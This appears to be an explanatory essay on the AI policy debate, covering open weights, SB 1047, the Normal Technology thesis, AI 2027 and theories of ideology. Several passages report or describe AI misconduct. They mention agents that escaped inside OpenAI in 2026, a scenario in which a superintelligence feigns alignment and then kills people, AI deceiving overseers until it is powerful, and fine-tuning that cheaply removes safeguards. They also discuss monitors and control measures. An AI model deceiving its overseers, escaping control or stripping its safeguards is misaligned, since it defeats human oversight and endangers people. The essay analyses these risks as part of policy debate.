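A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A company that keeps them private can let customers use the model over the internet, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. If the company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and change it. Many people call such models "open source", after the decades-old practice of sharing software code, though companies often publish the weights without the training data.

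Risk advocates fear the release of open weights because nobody can undo it. Anthropic was able to withdraw two of its models in June 2026 because customers used them through its own systems. If it had published the weights, copies would have remained on computers all over the world.

The safeguards in a published model are also easy to weaken. The Assembly committee compared the amount of data needed for fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of examples, with the amount used to train GPT-4. According to OpenAI's advice, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of words). According to a leaked and possibly unreliable description, GPT-4's original training used about 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A change in behaviour does not necessarily remove a safeguard, but removing one would take a tiny fraction of the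 effort that went into building the model.

Even very rare misuse matters when enough people have a copy. Suppose that a million people download a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to attempt a mass killing. The chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Accelerationists reply that almost all the other users would be on the defending side. Truthdig compares this argument to the American gun lobby's claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with one. Verdon calls the idea "emergent altruism", meaning that good results come from competition and from giving economic power to "the meek".

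Whether many good AI systems can stop a bad one depends on the kind of attack. An AI that can find a flaw in a program can usually help the program's owners fix it too, and they can send the repair to every user within days. Defenders have no comparable way to make people immune to a new virus. So the accelerationists' argument is fairly strong for hacking, provided the defenders find the flaws first, but weak for biological weapons.

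SB 1047 shows how hard it is to write a rule that satisfies both sides. The Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to build a shutdown capability into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would make it harder to publish the weights. The committee limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's own control and wrote that "the open source community can rest easy". The change reassured open-source developers because it excluded the copies that risk advocates worry about most. Developers still had to consider what others might do with altered versions of an open model before releasing it, so Meta's Rob Sherman had reason to argue, in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models".

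Many AI ethics researchers and sceptics also favour openness, though seldom because they expect competing AGIs. With the weights, a university can test a model for bias without the company's permission, and speakers of a language too small to interest a large company can adapt the model themselves. In 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement that called openness "an antidote, not a poison", and LeCun signed it. The following year, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argued that critics should measure only the *added* danger of an open model, compared with what people could already do using search engines or closed models. They found too little research to do this for most kinds of misuse. SB 1047 similarly excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

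That standard is sensible, but its results change as models improve. A published model that can only repeat what is in a library adds little danger, but one that can guide a beginner through every step of an experiment adds much more, even if each fact was already public.

Other ethics researchers think less of open weights. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who is president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, have argued that "open" AI leaves the largest companies in control of the chips, data and cloud services that everyone else needs. Open image models have also made it easier to produce fake sexual images of real people, one of the present harms these researchers care about most.

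The dispute about regulation therefore also divides people along a second axis. The people and companies below are examples, and some have changed their positions.

| | Mostly favour open weights | Wary of publishing the most capable models, or keep their own closed |
|---|---|---|
| Supported SB 1047 or similar rules | Buterin | Bengio, Hinton |
| Opposed SB 1047 or similar rules | Verdon, LeCun, Meta in 2024 | OpenAI in 2024 |

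Aschenbrenner does not fit the table. He wants to build superintelligence as fast as possible but also to guard its weights like a military secret, so wanting speed does not commit someone to supporting open weights.

Buterin attributes these alliances to differences in whom people distrust. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, he pointed out that distrust of authority is not limited to American libertarians. Many people might accept their own government controlling the world's most powerful AI, but hardly anyone would accept a major government picked at random. To people outside the United States, open weights can look like protection against depending on the US government or a company in San Francisco. A French civil servant could share this reason for openness with Verdon without sharing his philosophy.

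### The coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The argument over AI has also brought together people who usually oppose each other. The Future of Life Institute helped coordinate the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. Its 34 principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI, compulsory labels on AI-generated material, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

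Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the left-wing consumer campaigner Ralph Nader among the signatories. The American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders also signed, as did Bengio and Russell, who fear a catastrophe, and Whittaker, who has spent years criticising the industry's power.

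Torres places the two camps close together ideologically and AI ethics far from both. If that were right, an institute with roots in the transhumanist network should have found it easier to work with Andreessen than with Whittaker or a teachers' union. Instead, it sided with the unions and spent $8 million on a five-state advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human".

Torres can reasonably answer that political allies often want different things, and that an institute that hoped for a posthuman future might still campaign against the companies now trying to build it. But some of the declaration's demands would be awkward for such a group. A ban on legal personhood for AI, for example, would be a strange demand from a group that expected digital minds to be humanity's descendants. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, described the present course as a "race to replace" people. Either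 the institute has changed its aims, or it has accepted terms from its new allies that would obstruct them.

The one-ideology thesis also explains little about most of the other signatories. Teachers, actors and evangelical Christians had worries about work, children or the human soul that did not come from a transhumanist mailing list, and they used the risk advocates' campaign to voice them.

### How much the fighting proves

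Even when two groups spend tens of millions of dollars against each other, the amount is poor evidence of how far apart their beliefs are, because it depends on what they could gain or lose from the fight. The most expensive AI contest of 2026 was a primary between Democrats. The two leading candidates both campaigned on AI safety and would presumably have voted the same way on most bills.

Ordinary commercial interest could also explain sums of this size. If a law would cost an investor $5 billion, spending $50 million against it is worthwhile if that lowers the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, because one percent of $5 billion is $50 million. An investor who had never thought about superintelligence could do this calculation. Anthropic's donations could have a similar explanation, since rules that suit a cautious company may hurt its rivals. White points out that the industry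 is split on how it wants to be regulated.

People can also take opposite sides because of a belief they share. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin, called it "bizarre" that effective altruism had led some people to campaign for a pause and others to join the companies building AI. They accept the same principles and disagree about what would work. If Amodei and the pause campaigners can oppose each other while sharing a philosophy, a fight between Amodei and Andreessen does not prove that their philosophies differ.

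The conflict counts against one version of the critics' claim, that the two camps have the same effect. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exist because people worried about catastrophe pushed for them, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing a sponsor of one of the laws. Both laws also protect or inform people who have no interest in superintelligence. California employees who report a dangerous product have legal protection that would probably not exist if risk advocates and accelerationists had wanted the same thing from the state.

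## Critics who see doom and hype as one mistake

Some critics in the coalition against the AI companies think the risk advocates and the accelerationists make the same mistake. In their view, both camps believe the industry's claims about how powerful its machines are, or soon will be, and disagree only about whether to welcome that power.

These critics make at least three arguments: that warnings about AI advertise it, that talk of superintelligence works like a religion or a bid for power, and that both camps misjudge how technology spreads. Only the third has much bearing on whether the forecast is true, because a forecast can be correct even if it promotes AI or works like a religion or a bid for power.

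### Whether warnings advertise the product

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He was complaining less about companies than about academics and journalists who took the companies' boasts at face value and then described how terrible the results would be. For example, someone who warns that a social network can control its users' minds repeats what the company that runs it wants advertisers to believe.

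Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, apply similar reasoning to AI in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. In a passage reprinted in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI*, they object even to the name "AI", calling it a "marketing term" that refers to no coherent set of technologies. They write that companies use the term when they will profit from making people think their products resemble humans.

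The AI Now Institute calls AGI the argument to end all arguments. People who expect AGI to cure cancer and fix the climate will find it harder to object to the power station it needs. A warning of catastrophe can have the same effect, because a government that thinks AGI could destroy the world may want its own country's companies to build it first.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 revived the argument. Pitcher (2026) wrote in *AI alarmism is all too human* that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry announces that it will kill us all, because scare stories attract attention and investment. Coxon had expected this reaction and wrote in his resignation note, "This is not a marketing stunt," according to *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a mostly hostile history of the rationalists.

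Someone running a marketing stunt probably wouldn't give up shares in the company, even though they would say the same things. Yudkowsky has no AI product to sell. This kind of advertising also has a drawback for the companies, since fear of catastrophe helped produce the laws that now bind them in California and New York.

Even a sincere warning can work as an advertisement. A buyer who reads on a bottle of drain cleaner that it can cause burns also learns that it is strong. To find out whether the warning is exaggerated, one has to examine the contents of the bottle rather than the manufacturer's motives.

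### Prophecy and power

In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) describes belief in AGI as a cult whose members expect to create all-knowing, all-powerful beings and merge with them. Maréchal used to think these ideas too silly to argue with, but now does so because the believers are in power. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, its pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that the industry would soon build AGI or superintelligence. The sale briefly made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire. Maréchal borrows the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's phrase "coup from above" to describe billionaires who want a world where they no longer need other people's work or consent.

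James O'Sullivan made a less theological version of the case in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, which Noema magazine published in December 2025. He argued that forecasts of superintelligence are a source of power because they draw attention away from what companies do today and towards a future those companies offer to manage.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport suggests that the belief took hold after ChatGPT appeared. Rationalists had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence came, he argues, and many of them now began asking what would happen *when* it came and saw themselves as potential saviours of humanity. This may describe many people on LessWrong, but not the site's founder, Yudkowsky, who was already planning in 2000 to build a superintelligence by 2010.

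West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) extends the comparison to both camps and calls their quarrel "essentially a sectarian disagreement". The blog argues that believers care most that the change will be big and soon, and less about whether it will be wonderful or catastrophic.

The comparison may help explain why the forecast appeals to people, but a comforting or thrilling belief can still be true. Some AI forecasters also publish percentages and then grade their own predictions, which religious prophets seldom do.

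The charge about power doesn't depend on the comparison with religion, since people can use a true forecast to gain power as easily as a false one. But the charge fits some of the accused much better than others. Musk and Altman would become far more powerful if their companies built a superintelligence, while MIRI would gain much less from a treaty that stopped everyone from building one.

### How a technology spreads

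In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that both utopian and dystopian visions treat AI as something like a separate species. They see it instead as a tool that people can and should control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is trivial.

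Some readers find the name misleading. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan foresees AI that chief executives could trust with most of their big decisions, which does not sound normal. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe how a technology enters society, however capable it becomes.

They separate three stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products through the economy, as people adopt them and organisations change to use them. A laboratory breakthrough completes only the first stage, and different factors limit how fast each of the other two can happen.

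Electricity is their main example. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had still done little for productivity. Factory owners had swapped their steam engines for electric ones, but the large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also meant training and managing workers differently.

Innovation is slow where mistakes do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human, because it could play against itself and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but each round has to be safe enough for public roads, and the process has taken more than two decades. Much of what workers know is also unwritten, so an AI cannot learn it by reading.

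One objection is that people took up AI faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% who had adopted personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than a free chatbot, and that the figures don't show how many hours people spend using either.

It is also hard to predict a technology's effects from the technology alone. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened on the predicted scale, but few expected chatbots to flatter some users into delusions.

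The argument counts against accelerationists as much as against risk advocates. If hospitals, courts and factories are the bottleneck for AI, better models will bring the promised benefits only slowly. An accelerationist who wants cures might do more good by speeding up clinical trials. In July 2026 Narayanan also rejected the idea of racing another country to AGI, because he thinks no single milestone will release AI's economic value.

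### Control without alignment

Slow diffusion would not make anyone safe if a single AI could escape and do enormous damage, so Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument about control. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but they disagree with people like Yudkowsky about what happens next. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI will acquire power whatever its makers do, so everything depends on giving it the right goals first. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stop it from acquiring that power.

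Engineers already have many ways to do this without knowing the AI's ultimate goals. They can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, monitor it while it works, make its actions reversible, and cut it off automatically when it crosses a limit. They can also use simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones.

Alignment would not be enough in any case. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email to an office worker. The model has no way to distinguish phishing from advertising, because the request doesn't include the criminal's plan. Email filters and secure browsers offer better protection. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, and prefer it to denying most people access to powerful models.

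They also think that companies will reject dangerous systems before giving them much responsibility. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it, so it would never get to run a factory, let alone the world.

A more capable AI might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Astronomers faced similar uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. But they had seven years before the possible impact. If AI could become uncontrollable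 before researchers know whether the risk is real, people will have to decide how to respond before then too.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the speed limits, the claim that superintelligence is close to meaningless, and the idea that control is enough without alignment. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and quickly becomes superintelligent.

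The events of 2026 have given both sides some evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. But the agents that escaped in May did so inside OpenAI, and their reaching the internet did not depend on customers adopting them. In Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, OpenAI responded to the later attack on Hugging Face by pausing some of its training and adding monitors. Agents escaped again in September, however, so these fixes were incomplete.

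In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that their argument about jobs differs from their argument about misuse. Many readers accept the first and doubt the second, which is consistent because a hacker can use a new model the day it appears, even if law firms need twenty years to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

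### The joint statement with the authors of AI 2027

In July 2025 Kapoor and an AI 2027 co-author attended a two-day workshop whose participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. That November the two writing teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft.

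They defined "strong AGI" as something like humans in the cloud, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups expected AI to behave like a normal technology until it approached strong AGI. They agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it within a decade. As AI took over one task after another, people would no longer be able to switch to the remaining tasks, because the AI would be better at switching too.

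| Subject | What both groups accept | Where they still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI ability | AI may match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much a high score reveals about real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI might still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Whether engineers will fix this within about ten years or need much longer |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and nobody should rely on it alone | Whether other controls could hold a superhuman AI |
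| AI that improves AI | A secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous | Whether real-world obstacles would prevent such a burst |

The agreement extends to policy. Both groups want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check them, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They want governments to hire people who understand AI. They would not let today's AI run data centres, nuclear weapons or government departments. They also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, a view that Yudkowsky's critics and admirers might not expect from AI 2027.

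Even those authors thought "AGI in 2027" was faster than likely. Their median dates for strong AGI had moved from 2028 and 2031 to 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They did not think anyone could build strong AGI in a laboratory, since it would have to learn from long experience of the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a machine of this kind, if it came soon, would overturn their framework. In their view, then, any shared mistake lies in expecting strong AGI to come soon and in that way, not in what the risk advocates think it would do. Evidence can test that expectation.

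### Forecasts and results in 2026

One of the statement's joint forecasts, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks too cautious. The proofs of 2026 make another two-year wait seem unlikely, although mathematics is only one part of science and a mathematician guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd, who co-founded the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had also underestimated progress.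 He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

These results count against the advertising argument. If the companies' forecasts were mostly sales talk, they should have been among the worst, but they were among the best. Eighteen months is a short period, though, and almost any optimistic forecast looks accurate during a boom, even one made to sell a product.

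In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their own scenario, and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to 75%. The scenario had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. The same arithmetic at 75% gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power to delay it further, before counting any help from AI itself.

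Some critics of hype have done much worse. In November 2024 Ed Zitron, a widely quoted AI sceptic, called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Luu checked this against the accounts in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Meta was not dying, though advertising revenue doesn't prove that AI is useful, and one sceptic's errors don't discredit the others.

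Two days after Coxon resigned, Newport argued that the AI companies had no idea how to build a superintelligence and were "many, many" innovations away from one. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), he called talk of recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people avoid the technical difficulties. METR later estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. That estimate is a measurement of the process Newport had treated as rhetoric, though it does not show an intelligence explosion.

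### Why the economy has changed more slowly

Narayanan (2026) restated his view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July speech to a large machine learning conference in Seoul. He said that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. He denied being an AI sceptic, and added a fourth stage, in which whole industries reorganise around the technology. He thought this stage would take decades and had not really begun, even in software.

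One reason is that, in his team's measurements, the accuracy of leading AI agents rose dramatically over about two years, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% on a test might always succeed at the same 70% of the tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those. Or it might have a 70% chance of succeeding each time it tries any task, in which case it would get the same task right five times in a row only 17% of the time. Many tests give both agents the same score. METR's task lengths, which are based on a 50% success rate, are likewise a better guide to what AI can sometimes do than to what a bank would let it do unsupervised.

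Another reason is that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build, and then testing, maintaining and answering for it. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast and nothing else changes, a project that took 100 days will take about 70, and it would still take 67 if the coding took no time.

Narayanan also looked at companies that blamed AI for their layoffs of software engineers, and found that each was under financial pressure for other reasons. There are more radiologists now than a decade ago, when Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would soon be obsolete, partly because cheaper scans have increased demand for scanning. Translator employment has held roughly steady, although AI nearly matched human translators years ago.

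The AI business is still large. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December. But customers' spending on AI shows up in revenue immediately, while any gain in their output may take years.

The argument is weaker when AI companies use their own inventions, because they don't have to persuade a hospital or rebuild a factory before their researchers can use a new model. Narayanan's case against an explosion there rests on other obstacles. He pointed out that medical treatments need clinical trials lasting 10 to 15 years, and that chaos limits weather forecasts however clever the forecaster. He also thought AI was "nowhere close" to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months later. His wider point may survive,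 because he had allowed that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof. But creativity now looks like a weaker barrier.

He and Kapoor were clearer than most people in the debate about what would count against their view. In a footnote to the joint statement, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

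### Pinker, Williams and the limits of scepticism

Steven Pinker rejects predictions of doom more flatly. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he stood by his view that most of the scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which a machine turns our bodies into paperclips. But he does not dismiss risk advocates' whole outlook. He told Alexander that they agreed on almost everything, including rationality and effective altruism, "at least in their original, lower-case versions".

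Pinker's November essay opens with one of the endings of AI 2027, which Alexander helped to write. In that ending, a superintelligence pretends to be on humanity's side, brings cures and prosperity, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical account of the exchange, reports that Pinker dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points".

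Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection more fully. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Nobody has either kind of information about extinction by AI, so the estimates vary enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the worried group's typical answer was more than 150 times the sceptics'. That is a good reason to distrust any particular figure, including a very low one, so Pinker needs another argument to show that the danger is small.

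One of his arguments concerns whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, a question Shermer (2026) raised when introducing an interview with him in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. Risk advocates can grant that it need not, since Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis never relied on such a desire.

Robbins noticed that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Alexander is therefore closer to Pinker than to Yudkowsky on policy, although he shares Yudkowsky's forecast.

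Dan Williams sympathises with the sceptics but thinks they often overstate what they have shown. He accepts that the claim of a total transformation within a few years is about as extraordinary as claims get and needs extraordinary evidence, but he finds no sceptical argument decisive. In his view, the good ones show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual than the believers expect, which would still leave the believers right about the direction of change. He adds that a 2021 forecast of AI development up to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, has held up surprisingly well.

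This argument is persuasive against critics who call language models fancy autocomplete, but less so against Narayanan, who already expects a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution. The speed of change also matters, not only its direction. Coastal towns could adapt to a one-metre rise in sea level over four centuries by moving their buildings as they wore out, but the same rise over four years would be a disaster.

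### What would be left if the forecast were right

If superintelligence arrived within several years, Vinsel, Bender and Hanna would have been wrong to treat its power as hype. Their suspicion of the companies selling AI would still be useful, and people would need independent tests even more, because a company can describe a real danger in a way that makes its own product look like the solution.

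If an all-powerful machine could be built, the comparison with religion would be much weaker, because the believers would have been right. Maréchal's and O'Sullivan's worry about power would become much more serious. A few companies that only think they are building such a machine can waste a great deal of money and damage a democracy, but if they actually built one, others might be unable to stop them.

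Parts of the normal technology argument would hold for a while. Clinical trials would still take time, and a superintelligence could not experiment on people faster than they allowed. The claim that people can control AI without aligning it would be the hardest to defend, because AI 2027 predicts that controls other than alignment would fail just as AI becomes superhuman.

The two views would require opposite policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise is possible. Containing a superintelligence would probably mean restricting the most powerful models to very few people. Narayanan and Kapoor fear the people who would control those models, and want powerful AI spread widely enough that no government or company can dominate everyone else. If they are right, a law written to stop a superintelligence could create the concentration of power that Maréchal and O'Sullivan fear, but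 spreading the models could put a superintelligence beyond anyone's control if they are wrong.

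## Whether a shared forecast makes a shared ideology

If AI began to improve itself rapidly, Narayanan and Kapoor might come to share much of Yudkowsky's forecast, but it would be odd to say they had adopted his ideology. People can change a forecast in response to evidence and keep the rest of their outlook. The critics therefore need to show that doomers and accelerationists share more than a prediction about superintelligence.

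What a shared ideology requires beyond a shared forecast depends on what an ideology is, and scholars disagree about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), people use the word so differently that it may not stand for any one thing. The accounts given by the theorists Raymond Geuss, Michael Freeden and Sheila Jasanoff lead to different answers about whether doomers and accelerationists share an ideology.

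### Geuss: a world-view, a plan or a delusion

In the broadest descriptive sense given by the philosopher Geuss (1981, reprinted in Eagleton's *Ideology*, 1994), a group's ideology includes all its members' beliefs, values, habits and rituals, even those they disagree about. Every group has an ideology in this sense, so doomers and accelerationists have one ideology if we treat Silicon Valley as the group and two if we treat each camp as its own group.

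Geuss also describes a narrower sense, in which an ideology is a world-view. Its beliefs are widespread in the group, fit together, are hard to give up, strongly affect what people do, and deal with central matters such as death and work. The hope of a posthuman future meets most of these conditions for the transhumanists in both camps. But Verdon is "for death" and Yudkowsky is strongly against it, so even these two disagree about one of those central matters. Many other risk advocates, including the teachers' unions, never held transhumanist beliefs.

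An ideology can also be a plan of action based on an explicit theory of how society works. In this sense the camps clearly have two ideologies, since MIRI wants a treaty with inspectors and Verdon wants competition with as little central control as possible.

Critics usually use "ideology" in a harsher sense, to mean a kind of delusion. Geuss distinguishes three reasons for calling a set of beliefs deluded: something is wrong with the beliefs themselves, they serve a bad function, or they have a bad origin. These roughly match the claims that the two camps share content, effects and origins.

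A bad origin is a reason to suspect a belief, but it does not make the belief false. Geuss makes a possible exception for cases where people could not admit their motive for a belief to themselves, and admitting it would show them that they had no reason for the belief. One of the best examples in this debate is Bengio's old belief that catastrophic risk was remote. He admits he needed that belief for his work, so his lack of worry had a suspicious origin.

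Similarly, Geuss says a belief that helps powerful people is a delusion only if its holders would drop it once they learned whom it helps. Yudkowsky knows that Altman credits him with helping to inspire OpenAI. He is appalled, but he still thinks superintelligence would kill everyone.

Geuss's account of faulty beliefs is more damaging to some of those who share the forecast. One fault is to mistake something people are doing for a natural process outside their control. Another is to justify an action with a belief without noticing that the action helps to make the belief true. The belief that "AGI is coming whatever we do" can have both faults. Altman used it to argue for what became OpenAI, and OpenAI then made AI harder to stop.

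Ban advocates reject the belief that someone is bound to build AGI. So in Geuss's harsher sense of ideology, the important division is between people who hold this belief and people who think governments can prevent AGI. It splits the risk advocates, with Amodei in the first group and Yudkowsky in the second.

### Freeden: the same concepts with different neighbours

Freeden (2018), in *Political Philosophy and Ideology*, describes an ideology as a cluster of concepts that give each other meaning, never a single idea. For example, a liberal who connects liberty with developing one's individuality means something very different by it than a person who connects it with accumulating property without limit. Freeden sorts these concepts into core, adjacent and peripheral ones, according to *Rooms with shifting views* (1998), a Times Higher Education review of his main book.

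Intelligence is a core concept for both Yudkowsky and Verdon, but they link it to different ideas and reach opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky links it to goals, control and extinction, and so concludes that a more intelligent machine with the wrong goals would be more dangerous. Verdon associates it with energy, competition and markets, even regards capitalism as a form of intelligence, and thinks more intelligence is nearly always good.

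This suggests two ideologies, though Torres could use Freeden's method to disagree. Liberals have argued for more than a century about how much weight to give markets and welfare, and Freeden treats both sides as liberals. Torres could say that a posthuman civilisation in space is the core for both camps, and that views about risk and regulation are only adjacent. That is plausible for the longtermists whom Torres quotes beside Verdon, but much less so for Bengio, whose position is mostly about risk and regulation.

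Freeden's work on nationalism may fit the forecast better. *Is Nationalism a Distinct Ideology?* (Freeden, 1998) argues that nationalism can look like a "thin-centred" ideology, one with too few ideas of its own to answer most political questions. It makes more sense as part of a fuller "host" ideology, whether liberal, conservative or fascist.

A belief that superintelligence is near is at least as thin an ideology as nationalism. It does not settle how to run schools, tax the rich or treat immigrants. Steve Bannon combines his opposition to AI with right-wing populism, Abdul El-Sayed with left-wing economics, and Yudkowsky with transhumanism. People can agree that superintelligence is coming without sharing an ideology, just as liberals and fascists can both be nationalists.

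### Jasanoff: a future that people want

Jasanoff, who studies science and society at Harvard, developed the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary" with Sang-Hyun Kim. They first used it in 2009 to compare nuclear power in the United States and South Korea (Nerlich 2015). *Shaping the future* (Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne) quotes Jasanoff's later definition, which begins "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions include an idea of the social order that technology will make possible. According to Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, she extended the term from nations to companies and social movements.

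An imaginary is a vision of a desirable future. Hardly anyone wants the catastrophe that risk advocates predict, so a warning of doom is not itself an imaginary. We have to ask what the person giving the warning hopes for once the danger has passed. Torres asks the same question, and the answer often supports Torres's argument. Musk and Yudkowsky, for example, both hope that minds of some kind will spread through space.

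People who disagree about a policy, such as a treaty, could still share an imaginary. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* distinguishes imaginaries from policy agendas, which are more explicit and more directed at particular goals. But these people would need similar ideas about social order as well as a similar picture of the future, and a society with Verdon's thousand competing AGIs differs from one in which inspectors count everyone's AI chips.

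People can also build an imaginary around refusing a technology. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society describes research on how Austria came to see itself as free of nuclear power and genetically modified food. Many supporters of the Pro-Human AI Declaration seem to have a vision of this kind, in which people keep their work and their relationships, and machines remain tools. So Jasanoff's theory supports Torres's view of the transhumanists in both camps, but also suggests the movement against superintelligence now contains at least two visions.

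### What the camps can share

Some theorists distinguish beliefs about how the world is, how it ought to be, and how to get things done. In this debate, these are the forecast, the values and the programme. A vocabulary is distinct from all three. The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that people absorb a language and concepts from their society as well as beliefs (discussed in Buchanan and Levinson, *Theories of Ideology*, 2025).

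The table's entries for AI ethics draw on *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), which calls for democracy, participation and "epistemic justice", meaning a fair hearing for everyone's knowledge. The people named are examples, and others in similar positions would give different answers.

| | Forecast | Values | Programme | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban advocate (Yudkowsky) | Superintelligence may come soon and would probably kill everyone | Survival, then a future full of minds that care about each other | Stop it by treaty | Alignment, extinction |
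| Company leader who warns while building (Amodei) | Very powerful AI within years, with huge benefits and serious dangers | Health, democracy, survival | Build it carefully and slow the whole industry | Alignment, pacing |
| E/acc writer (Verdon) | AI will transform civilisation, but without a sudden explosion | Growth, measured in energy, and freedom from central control | Let many groups compete | Entropy, energy, acceleration |
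| AI ethics researcher (Gebru) | Talk of AGI distracts from what AI does now | Justice, democracy, participation | Regulate present systems and protect workers | Bias, power, harm |

Yudkowsky and Amodei make similar forecasts but disagree strongly about whether anyone should build the AI they forecast. Amodei and Verdon both build AI but disagree about how much the government should oversee it. Knowing a person's entry in the first column isn't enough to work out the other three.

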